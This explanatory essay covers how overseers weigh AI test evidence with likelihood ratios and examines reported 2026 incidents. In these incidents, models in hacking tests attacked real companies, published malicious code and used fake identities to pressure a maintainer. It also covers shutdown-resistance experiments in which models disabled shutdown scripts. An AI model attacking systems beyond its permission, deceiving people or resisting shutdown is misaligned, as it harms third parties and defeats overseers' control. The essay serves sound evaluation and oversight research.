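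To get from the ratio to a belief, an overseer also needs a starting point. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that the rival is true:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model readily obeys instructions hidden in web pages. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An outside evaluator plants such an instruction in a test, and the model emails a password to a stranger. If a model with this weakness would fail the test 90% of the time and a model without it only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90. The new odds are 0.25 × 90 = 22.5, or a probability of about 96%.

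Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the weakness, and 180 of those leak the password. Eight of the other 800 leak it too. So 180 of the 188 leaks, or 96%, come from models with the weakness.

The log of 500 refusals is much weaker evidence that a model is safe to run a company's email. Suppose that 60% of models that are safe with email would refuse all 500 blunt requests, and that 50% of unsafe ones would too. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so an overseer who started out 50% confident that the model was safe with email should move to about 55%.

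### Adding doubt about authenticity

Both calculations assume that the record is genuine. If it might be a forgery, the overseer could be looking at it for either of two reasons: the test really produced this result, or somebody made it up. Let *a* be the probability that the record is genuine, and *p₁* and *p₀* the probabilities that a genuine test would give this result if the claim is true and if the rival is true. Let *f* be the probability that a forger would produce this particular record, and assume for now that it is the same in both cases. Adding the two routes together gives a new ratio:

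[*a*·*p₁* + (1 − *a*)·*f*] / [*a*·*p₀* + (1 − *a*)·*f*]

The table sets *f* at 1, which means that any forger would certainly have produced this record.

| Probability that the record is genuine | Password transcript (*p₁* = 0.9, *p₀* = 0.01) | Refusal log (*p₁* = 0.6, *p₀* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 1.16 |
| 99% | 45 | 1.20 |
| 99.9% | 82 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 90 | 1.20 |

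Raising *a* from 90% to 99.9% makes the password transcript about ten times as strong, but it barely affects the refusal log. Whatever the values of *a* and *f*, the likelihood ratio stays between 1 and *p₁*/*p₀*. Signatures and secure hardware can therefore preserve a test result's weight as evidence, but they can't add to it.

Doubt about authenticity also limits the ratio. If *a* is 90% and *f* is 1, the ratio cannot exceed 10, even if the genuine result would be certain under the claim and impossible under the rival. Similarly, if a laboratory wrongly reports a DNA match once in 1,000 comparisons, a match it reports can't have a ratio above about 1,000, however rare the profile.

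The probability *a* has to be the overseer's estimate before reading the record, because surprising contents are themselves a reason for suspicion and the formula already accounts for that. With the 20% starting point above, a transcript that seemed 90% likely to be genuine before anyone opened it is only about 63% likely to be genuine once the overseer has read about the leaked password. An overseer who put 63% into the formula would count the same doubt twice.

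### Why the ratio alone isn't enough

The formula is a special case of one that Schum and Martin derived for witnesses. A witness testifies to an event that bears on the defendant's guilt. To weigh the testimony, a juror needs the probability that the witness would report the event if it happened (the hit rate) and if it didn't (the false-positive rate). For a test record, the hit rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)·*f*, because a forger might invent a result that really occurred. The false-positive rate is (1 − *a*)·*f*.

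Schum and Martin point out that the calculation must include each probability of the event separately, because their ratio doesn't show how rare the event is. In their example, 0.40/0.10 and 0.04/0.01 both equal 4. If a record of either event is certainly genuine, its ratio is also 4. With a 10% chance of forgery and *f* at 1, the ratio falls to 2.4 for the common event and about 1.2 for the rare one. Records of rare behaviour, which includes much of what overseers fear most from AI, therefore need better proof of origin than records of common behaviour.

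Schum and Martin also found that a weak link weakens a chain of inference equally wherever it occurs, provided each step depends only on the next one up. The strength of the weakest link is an upper limit on the strength of the whole chain.

### When a forger has a motive

The formula changes if forgery is more likely to produce the record under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a developer offers a clean test log as evidence that its model is safe. Without forgery, a safe model would produce a clean log 90% of the time and an unsafe model 30% of the time, so a genuine clean log has a likelihood ratio of 3.

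If the model is unsafe, anyone who tampers with the log probably wants to hide failures, so we can assume that a forged log would always be clean. If the model is safe, there are few failures to hide, so the most likely forger is a rival who wants the model to look bad, and only 10% of forged logs might be clean. The overseer now needs two values of *f*, 0.1 on the top line and 1 on the bottom.

If the log has a 90% chance of being genuine, the ratio is 2.2. At 50%, it is 0.77, so a clean log becomes slight evidence that the model is unsafe. If investigators prove that the log is a forgery, the ratio is 0.1, or ten to one in favour of "unsafe". Better security can move the ratio from below 1 to above 1, but it can't raise it above 3, the ratio when the log is certain to be genuine.

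Schum and Martin reached the same conclusion about witnesses. If someone's readiness to testify depends on whether the defendant is guilty, their behaviour is evidence as well as what they report. They also found that silence or missing evidence can be as informative as direct testimony, so an overseer has reason to draw conclusions from a registered test run that has no result.

It is hard to estimate how probable a forgery is under each hypothesis. Friedman (1992), in *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin*, a comment on Schum's work, suggests telling each side's story forwards, from the disputed event to the evidence. For the leaked transcript in which a model switches off its monitoring, one story is that the model did this, the system logged it, and an employee copied and posted the log. In the other, the model never switched off its monitoring, and somebody with a grudge against the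 company wrote and posted the text. The overseer then estimates how probable each story is, step by step. Friedman thinks people find this easier than reasoning backwards from the document to its cause.

### What 520 clean answers are worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the likelihood ratio to clean results, in which a model answers every test prompt without producing anything harmful. Its main example has 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

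The claim is that the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. The rival claim is one in 2,000, because a 50% reduction in harm is, according to Kaur, the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. The worse model would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts 59% of the time, and the better one 77% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. After a test with no harmful answers, an overseer who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the worse one only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

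The same reasoning shows how many prompts a test needs. Let *p* be the higher harm rate and *rp* the lower one, so that *r* is 0.5 if the lower rate is half the higher one. Each clean answer multiplies the odds on the higher rate by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*), so *n* independent clean answers multiply them by that fraction to the power *n*. Suppose the overseer wants to multiply the odds by *τ* or less, where *τ* = 0.1 means cutting them to a tenth. Taking logarithms and dividing by a negative number, which reverses the inequality, gives

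*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

The approximation works when *p* is small. It shows that a harm ten times as rare needs about ten times as many prompts.

| Harm rates compared | Clean answers needed to halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
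| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts are enough to meet the first two standards but not the third, and a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of about 14. Kaur uses this to argue against people who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. The tests work well for common harms, but for rare ones they need to be far larger than any of the eight test sets Kaur examined, the largest of which had 2,100 items. If 100,000 independent prompts is the practical limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that overseers would need other evidence for a danger that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular danger is.

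Kaur shows that no summary or relabelling of the raw results can raise the limit on what they can prove, just as a signature cannot. A more sensitive scorer that also detects borderline harm can raise it, because it increases the rate of the event the test counts.

However, the figure of 0.77 depends heavily on the rival hypothesis, so anyone who quotes a likelihood ratio has to state both hypotheses. If the overseer is asking whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.05%, the same 520 clean answers favour the lower rate by about 143 to one. They are strong evidence against a 1% rate, even though they are poor evidence that a developer has halved an already low rate.

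The weight of a single failure also depends on which claims are being compared. If one of the 520 answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio for a rate of 0.1% against 0.05% is 1.54, which is mild evidence for the higher rate. For 1% against 0.5%, one failure favours the lower rate by almost seven to one, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. But if the question is whether the model can produce some dangerous output, one reproducible example is nearly conclusive. Kaur warns against comparing the weight of that example with that of a clean result, because they bear on different questions.

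### The surgeons' version

Kaur claims no new mathematics and traces the bound to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Under their rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still reasonably have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. At that rate, the chance of seeing no events is about 5%, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

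Doctors need the rule because a surgeon's perfect record can rest on very few operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a disaster. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out only a complication rate above about 5%. For 520 clean AI answers, the exact calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174.

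If the rival is a model that never causes harm (*r* = 0) and *τ* is 0.05, the sample-size formula reduces to the rule of three, *n* ≈ 3/*p*. At a harm rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 prompts. Kaur lists this figure separately, as the number needed to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. It is smaller than the 458 in the table mainly because a 1% model is much easier to distinguish from a harmless model than from a 0.5% model.

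### Tests that a safe model fails too

A skilled attacker can sometimes learn more from one attempt than from thousands of prompts on a fixed list. Let *q₁* be the probability that a red-teaming campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and *q₀* the same probability for an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptably safe is (1 − *q₁*)/(1 − *q₀*).

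In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or nine to one in favour of "safe". A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe models 0.05%.

Suppose the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of model. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 if it succeeds and 0.1/0.1 if it fails, which is 1 either way. Repeating the campaign a hundred times only multiplies 1 by itself, so the results are no evidence of which kind of model was tested, although a 90% success rate might look impressive in a report. The attack might still reveal a fault that the developer should fix.

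Attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for safe models. Kaur recommends estimating *q₁* by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the result. The estimate will be too high if the model under test, unlike the reference model, recognises the test and hides its ability. Estimating *q₀* is even harder, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptably safe. An upper limit on *q₀* is still useful, since it gives a lower limit on how well the campaign separates the two kinds of model.

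An attacker's campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. Each message depends on the replies to earlier ones, so treating them as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial requires another attacker who starts without the first one's notes.

### Where do the starting odds come from?

Overseers can agree on a likelihood ratio and still reach different conclusions, because they started with different beliefs. With a ratio of 90, someone who started at 1% should end at about 48%, while someone who started at 20% should end at about 96%. Nobody has a long record of similar models that could be used to calculate the right starting point.

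A common response is to choose a "noninformative" prior, a neutral-looking set of starting beliefs, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that these priors can lead to conflicting advice when no events have occurred. After 520 clean answers, an overseer who began by treating every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect about one harmful answer in 522. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the overseer should expect about one in 1,042. Over a million similar requests, the choice of prior alone changes the expected number of harmful answers by roughly 950.

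Using the upper limit from the rule of three as a cautious estimate can also backfire. If a developer tests a new model on 100 prompts and its old one on 520, and neither produces a harmful response, the upper limits on their harm rates are about 3% and 0.6%. An overseer who treated these limits as the actual rates would keep the old model, even with good reasons to think the new one safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead, by putting all the available information into the prior. For a model, that might include how its predecessors behaved and what its developer changed.

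The overseer can also start from the decision and work out how strong the evidence must be. If approving an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule is to approve only when the odds of "unsafe" are 1 to 100 or lower. An overseer who starts at even odds needs evidence that cuts them to a hundredth, while one who starts at 1 to 10 needs evidence that cuts them only to a tenth. Both might accept the same test if it was strong enough, without either having to adopt the other's prior.

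### Trials that repeat one another

The formula for clean results assumes that each answer is an independent trial. But test writers often produce prompts from templates, so some requests may paraphrase others, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) explains that near-duplicates add little information after the first, so the number of prompts overstates how much evidence a test provides.

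Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a cluster are. If 520 prompts come in clusters of 25 with *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the test is equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. A clean result would then cut the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of only about two, compared with 14 if all 520 prompts were independent. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering itself for exact work.

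*ρ* can be larger in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts, used repeatedly on different models and settings. With a measured *ρ* of 0.171, the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so the published margins of error were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings held in a check that allowed for the repetition.

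Sampling several responses to each prompt can also make it unclear what a count refers to. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

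Scorers can also repeat one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges from seven model families classify 1,000 items. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The figure applies only to those judges on that task, but it's a good reason not to treat nine agreeing models as nine confirmations. People make this mistake with human witnesses too. A second witness who reports the same event adds nothing if the first is perfectly credible. Schum and Martin found that their subjects tended to count corroborating testimony twice when they judged a body of evidence as a whole.

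An overseer can still use likelihood ratios, but can multiply the ratios for two results only if, under each hypothesis, knowing one result would not change the probability of the other.

### Numbers that somebody made up

Many of the numbers in this section are invented, including the 90% and 1% for the password test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the modern criticism of this kind of calculation to Laurence Tribe's work in 1971, but reports that likelihood ratios have become common measures of relevance.

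Lund and Iyer (2017) make a narrower objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They accept that people can use Bayes' rule to revise their own beliefs, but find no basis in the theory for an expert to supply a likelihood ratio for others to use. They call the ratio "subjective and personal" because each person has to use their own probabilities.

The objection is sound, and it applies to AI. An expert hired by the developer should give the regulator the counts, the test conditions and the reasons for each estimate, not just say that a log has a ratio of 90, so that the regulator can replace any number they don't believe. Even Kaur's results rest on assumed harm rates, because published estimates are scarce.

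An overseer can still settle some questions with rough numbers. Suppose one expert puts the ratio for a genuine refusal log at 1.1 and another puts it at 2. An overseer who started at 50% would end at 52% with the first figure and 67% with the second. If the overseer requires 95% before approving the model, the log is not enough on either estimate, whatever the value of *a*, so the overseer doesn't need to decide which expert is right.

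Some evidence suggests that breaking a judgment into parts helps. When Schum and Martin asked people to assess the value of a whole body of evidence at once, their answers varied most and often pointed in the opposite direction from the answers they gave by other methods. People agreed most when they judged the individual steps and the researchers combined the results. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Schum and Martin acknowledge that there is no uncontroversial standard for the right answer. But two experts who write down separate values for *a*, *p₁* and *p₀* can at least find out where they disagree.

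### How much evidence is there?

In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from what he called "weight", which a single ratio leaves out. Probability depends on the balance between the evidence for and against the conclusion, while weight in Keynes's sense is the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always increases this weight. In an example from *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*, a forecast of a calm day makes wind less probable but gives the listener more evidence about whether it will be windy.

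Suppose one model fails one of ten independent tests and another fails 100 of 1,000. Both have an observed failure rate of 10%. If each then passes ten more tests, the first model's rate falls to 5%, while the second's falls only to 9.9%. An overseer who saw only "10%" could not tell that one estimate was much more sensitive to new results.

Bayesian methods can represent this difference if the overseer assigns a probability to each possible harm rate instead of using a single estimate. The probabilities would be spread over a wide range for the first model and a narrow range for the second. Keynes's point is therefore mainly a reason to report the amount of evidence along with its balance.

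It also exposes a weakness in the approval rule based on costs. If an unsafe release would cost 100 times as much as a delay, and an overseer thinks the odds of "unsafe" are one in 100, the rule allows release without testing. The calculation is correct, but the overseer's odds might rest on years of results from similar models or on a hunch. The odds look the same either way, so an outsider would have good reason to ask what they were based on.

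Keynes was unsure how much practical difference his idea made ("I remain uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it"), and he saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. A sensible place to start is how much time and money the next test would take. If the overseer is at 55% after reading the refusal log, and a test with email access would take a few days, there is little excuse for deciding without it.

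## What does a red-team transcript show about why a model acted?

An overseer who learns that a model emailed a password to a stranger will want to know why, and whether it would do the same to a customer. A red-team transcript seems to show why, because most current models write out their reasoning before they act. In July 2026 Anthropic relied on such reasoning to explain publicly why its models had attacked real companies, but it withdrew the explanation six weeks later.

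People offer transcripts in support of three different propositions:

1. The model produced these words and actions.
2. It acted for a particular reason.
3. It would act the same way in ordinary use.

An authentic, complete transcript usually settles what the model did, and outsiders can often confirm this from their own records, as when a website keeps a copy of what the model posted. The transcript also contains evidence of why the model acted, but much of that evidence is the model's own account, which needs the same caution as a suspect's statement to the police. Judging how the model would act in situations the test did not include always requires evidence from outside the transcript.

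### Three break-ins

Anthropic's explanation concerned the hacking tests that a configuration error had left open to the internet. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines three of the incidents in depth.

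The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a software package containing malicious code in a public repository, planning for a user at the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that open new packages in isolation to look for threats. But one of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

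In the second incident, an unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the machine, broke into strangers' systems, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the company's user records and altered some of them.

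Anthropic accepts the first proposition, that its models did these things, and it has published the whole Mythos 5 transcript.

### What the models said they believed

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was its chain of thought, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation. That reading of the evidence was natural, since the prompts stated that the models had no access to the real internet.

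But the chain of thought was weak evidence for that claim. A model that had honestly concluded it was in a simulation would write that its surroundings were simulated, but so would a model whose reasoning leaned towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task. If both are about equally likely to write the sentence, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, however often it appears.

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a similar incident in its own tests and was more careful about the same point. Its *Incident Report* says AISI could not yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario, because the analysis had given "a mixed picture".

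In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic considered readings of the models' internal activity only weak support for this new explanation. Its other evidence came from three ways of studying a transcript.

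### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought can show whether a consideration came up and how the model responded to it. Mythos 5 noted that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". Before its next action, it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It later treated the security firms' scanners that installed its package as scripted actors in the exercise.

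To measure this bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies rated 79% of the outputs as likely signs of a real system. In the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted only about 1% of the outputs that way in its chain of thought. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

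The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the copies were asked a question that the model was not asked during the run. Excluding the 27% makes little difference, since the share stays below 2%. A stronger objection is that the copies had not read the prompt. Someone with good reason to think a network is fake should need more evidence to change their mind than someone with no opinion. But the evidence kept accumulating, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The prompt can explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

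The research model ran such tests at great length and still reached the wrong answer. Copies shown its evidence piece by piece judged 66% of it to be real, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed that stretch of the transcript, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

This method is limited because, as Anthropic acknowledges, language models do not always write down everything that affects their behaviour. A chain of thought that never mentions harm is therefore poor evidence that the risk of harm played no part. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the passages and could not check all the classifications by hand. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces a program for reviewing long transcripts, warns that such automated judgments can be wrong or misleading and tells reviewers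 to look at the passages behind them. Anthropic puts more trust in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, since a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. A slightly miscalibrated grader could not produce a gap as wide as 79% to 1%, but it could easily produce some of the smaller differences in the report.

### Asking the model

In the second method, researchers cut a transcript off, insert a question from a human, and record the model's reply. They can repeat this as often as they like, at any point in the run, which nobody can do with a human suspect.

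Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the malicious package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th action. Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful, and the decline as a sign that its earlier choices biased how it read the evidence.

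The share then jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. The compaction did not change whether the internet was real, so the jump must have come from the change in the text the model was reading. That makes it hard to treat any of these answers as reports of a settled belief.

The model's answers also depended on how questions were worded. It often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But a promise of privacy may also suggest to the model that there is something to confess, so the answers it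 gives under that promise are not necessarily more honest.

The answers also contradicted one another. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back its actions. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5% and, when challenged, called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. Anthropic points out that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which.

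Opus 4.7's answers about permission look like a confession. When asked whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the permission did not cover this. A lawyer would object that the second question was leading. The concession shows that the model can recognise the problem when someone points it out, but not that it had recognised the problem during the attack. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the run without any questions, permission came up in the chain of thought in only 1.5% of cases.

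### Resampling an edited transcript

In the third method, resampling, researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, usually after changing something it had read, and count how often it still takes the action. If a belief caused the action, weakening the evidence for that belief should make the action less common.

| Edit to the Mythos 5 transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real network, added when the model was about to commit to the malicious package | It wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
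| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never published by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, placed last | It stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The model wrote about its doubts eight times as often, but its conduct barely changed. The second row shows that the model did act differently once the transcript left no doubt that the target was real. Together, the results suggest that the model would stop only when it was practically certain of hitting a real target, which most people would call reckless in a human. But the model may have treated the blunt sentence more as an order than as evidence.

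The last three rows support another explanation, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect. An instruction that nearly always worked when it was fresh was less than half as effective after the model had acted for three turns. On this account, Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already begun.

Resampling also changed the meaning of the research model's transcript, which ends with the model recognising that a company is real and leaving it alone. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If whatever kept it going for the first ten actions also kept it going afterwards, the chance would stay near 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, an overseer who read only the original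 transcript would have thought the model far more cautious than it was.

The research model's case also points to a cause outside the model. In the original test, the model could not end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When Anthropic rewrote the instructions to allow this, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on what it was told about permission. Its chain of thought had already described the company as real, and adding a record that showed the business was several years old barely changed how often it acted against the company, from 69% of replays to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading data, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The edits distinguished a model that discounted the evidence that the company was real from one that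 treated being able to reach a system as permission to access it. Someone who read only the three transcripts might well have given them a single explanation, such as "the models thought it was a game".

Anthropic lists several weaknesses in this method. The inserted evidence cannot perfectly imitate the original environment, and in the longer replays another Claude model had to invent the replies from the outside world. The replays also begin partway through, so a model may continue misbehaving because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. A further difficulty is that resampling measures what would change the model's behaviour from a given point, which may differ from what caused its behaviour in the original run. An edited transcript is also no longer the record of a test, so researchers need to store it separately from the original.

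Anthropic says that in practice it most trusts chains of thought and the model's answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but it seems backwards for deciding why a model acted. Both methods depend on the model knowing its own reasons and reporting them faithfully, which was in doubt in this case.

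### The British incident

AISI's incident came from a single hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, out of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so they could download tools.

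Two studies of the incident appeared on 23 October. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared the model's conduct with its answers to questions. They took a summary of the run from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Some copies of the model then answered questions about the situation, while others resumed the task.

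When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the copies that resumed the task kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section that told the model not to attack, 3 of 25 copies still did.

These results fit Anthropic's finding that stated doubts had little influence on the model's actions. But the gap between what models say and what they do depends partly on the question. Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap in six of the seven models they compared when they asked whether the attack would harm a real person, but a clear gap in just three when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

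Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated that they considered invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the maintainer could not be a stranger because no genuine exercise would authorise an attack on one. This assumes that somebody had authorised the attack. Every invalid reason favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect it arose because training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

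The summary Mythos 5 wrote for itself during the test helps to explain how the original run went so wrong. It used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so after each compaction the model read its own earlier guess as established fact. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones before their experiments, so the copies that attacked had less slanted information than the original model.

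Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same nine runs and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The transcript can prove that the identities were false and that the model meant them to influence the maintainer's decision. It is harder to say whether the model was being dishonest towards a person, because it had described the maintainer as part of the game. Anthropic's choice of words suggests that it by then gave little weight to such descriptions.

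The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested. Their agreement carries some weight, but less than two separate confirmations would, because the teams studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differed over whether newer models attacked less because they were better trained or because they were better at recognising tests.

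### Who is doing the explaining?

Anthropic made the model, commissioned the tests, chose the experiments and published the results, and it sells related models. The July explanation suited the company, because a configuration error is easier to fix than a model that finds reasons to disregard evidence of harm. The September explanation was less convenient, which makes it more believable. The same report concludes that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Both conclusions favour Anthropic, so they deserve closer examination.

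AISI is more independent of Anthropic, but it is not neutral about its own accident. It admits in its report that it failed to revisit its decision to leave internet access open as models became more capable. It also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Explaining the accident mainly through the model's reasoning draws attention away from these errors. However, AISI describes them openly and notes that the model misbehaved even in some runs where it had the instructions to solve the task as intended.

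METR, the independent evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. No findings from either investigation appear to be public yet. In October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the internal report it reviewed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The review can't substitute for an independent reading of the transcripts.

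### Disobedience or an unclear instruction?

None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents said which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its models to avoid deceiving people, because it had been unclear that models with safety training needed this instruction. Some behavior that seems to show a bad motive may therefore result from incomplete instructions. Researchers had already debated this possibility in 2025.

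Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script and carried on, including in seven of the 100 runs where Palisade had asked it to allow the shutdown. Readers could easily take the transcripts as signs of an urge to survive.

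Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and proposed a simpler cause. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade answered with a larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), in which some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to, at rates as high as 97% in some conditions. Wording still made a large difference, and models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules.

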